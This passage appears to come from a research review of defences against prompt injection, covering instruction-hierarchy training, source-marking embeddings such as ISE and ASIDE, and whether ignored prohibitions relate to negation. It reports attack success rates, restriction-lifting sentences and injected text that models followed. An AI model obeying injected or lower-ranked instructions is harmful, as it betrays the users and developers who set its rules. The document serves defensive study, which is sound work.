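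One defence against prompt attacks assumes that models can learn whom to obey without a new architecture. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about whether a user's request conflicts with the system message.

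OpenAI currently ranks instructions in the system message first, followed by those from the developer, the user and tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with those above it. If the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks what a pixel is, the model should define it without using the word.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. (The first author is not the Guo of the study on agents.) Another model wrote new conflicting messages throughout training, and a program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contained no real conflict, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

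After training, the model's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human attackers, who could keep revising their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. On an internal test of prompt injection, the score rose from 44% to 100%. Performance on conflicts between the system and the developer stayed at 86%, and the model did slightly worse on two measures of ordinary chat quality. An attacking model trained against the trained model also succeeded increasingly often as its training continued.

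These gains show that much improvement is possible with the existing architecture. The main results don't compare the same attack at different positions, so they don't show whether the model learned to recognise roles, positions or typical attacks.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the 2024 hierarchy, then tested it with a sentence lifting its restrictions, placed in either the system message or the user's message. A model that distinguishes roles should give the sentence more weight in the system message. The trained model refused 99.2% of requests with the sentence in the system message and 99.8% with it in the user's message. Before this training, the figures were 74% and 100%, so training had made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence.

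*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that current models do poorly when two complete goals conflict, a case missing from earlier training sets. It trains on 9,544 preference pairs with such conflicts.

### Marking the source in the architecture

The other approach assumes the model lacks a signal it needs. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that positional encodings contain a token's location but not its source. A model can guess the source from the location, but the guess may be wrong.

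Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a learned vector to each token according to whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message, outside data or the model's output. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report average gains in resistance of up to 15.75 percentage points on one set of attacks and 18.68 on another. They acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attacks that adapt to it.

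*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of entries (a, b) into (−b, a). Unlike the rotation in RoPE, this one is the same at every position, so it marks a token's source rather than its position.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Compared with the standard architecture, the ASIDE architecture raised a score for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 points. The average success rate of injected text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on the BIPIA-text test and from 45% to 36% on another. The average didn't change on RuLES, which tests whether users can persuade a model to break its rules.

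Another experiment tested whether the rotation caused the improvement. When injected text in a finished ASIDE model received the unrotated vectors normally reserved for instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often, even though the words and their positions stayed the same. This shows that the lack of a signal marking where text comes from is one cause of prompt injection. It can't be the only cause, because many attacks still succeeded with the signal in place.

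The evidence for ISE is less consistent. Wu and colleagues found that it raised Llama-2-13B's average resistance from 50.6% to 66.4% without training on attacks. Zverev and colleagues tested the same base model on similar attacks and found that ISE lowered attack success only from 45.3% to 44.2%. This may be because ISE's effect fades within the model. In their measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, both methods made instructions and data perfectly distinguishable at the input, but with ISE the distinction fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model.

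Later designs try to keep the signal strong. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds it at every layer and reports 1.6 to 9.2 times more robustness to attacks optimised against the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tracks where text came from, which cut the success rate of one such attack on Llama-3-8B from 50.71% to 1.44%. However, when *Heads of Security* (2026) adapted ASIDE to the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the model became worse at calling tools.

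The two approaches are compatible, since a model needs both a signal that identifies the source of text and training to act on that signal. Researchers could test whether a model had been using position to infer the source by moving the same text around a prompt, with and without ASIDE's rotation. If it had, position should have a smaller effect with the rotation.

### Ignored prohibitions

Any link between these failures and negation errors is conjecture. Many rules that attackers try to break contain "not" or "never", and a model that overlooked the "never" in "never reveal the password" would reveal it. But the negation experiments found that models do register these words, though often too weakly, and they tested factual answers and opinions, not whether models follow rules.

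Other text in the prompt can also make a model abandon a rule that has no negation in it. The OpenAI training set includes both prohibitions, such as not revealing a PIN, and positive requirements, such as using the word "kiwi" or answering in a certain format. Guo and colleagues combine the two kinds in their main results, so the overall gain doesn't show whether prohibitions are harder to enforce. A direct test would state the same rule with and without a negation, for example "do not answer in English" and "answer only in a language other than English", and pair each version with the same conflicting request. If negation were part of the problem, the model would break the first version more often.
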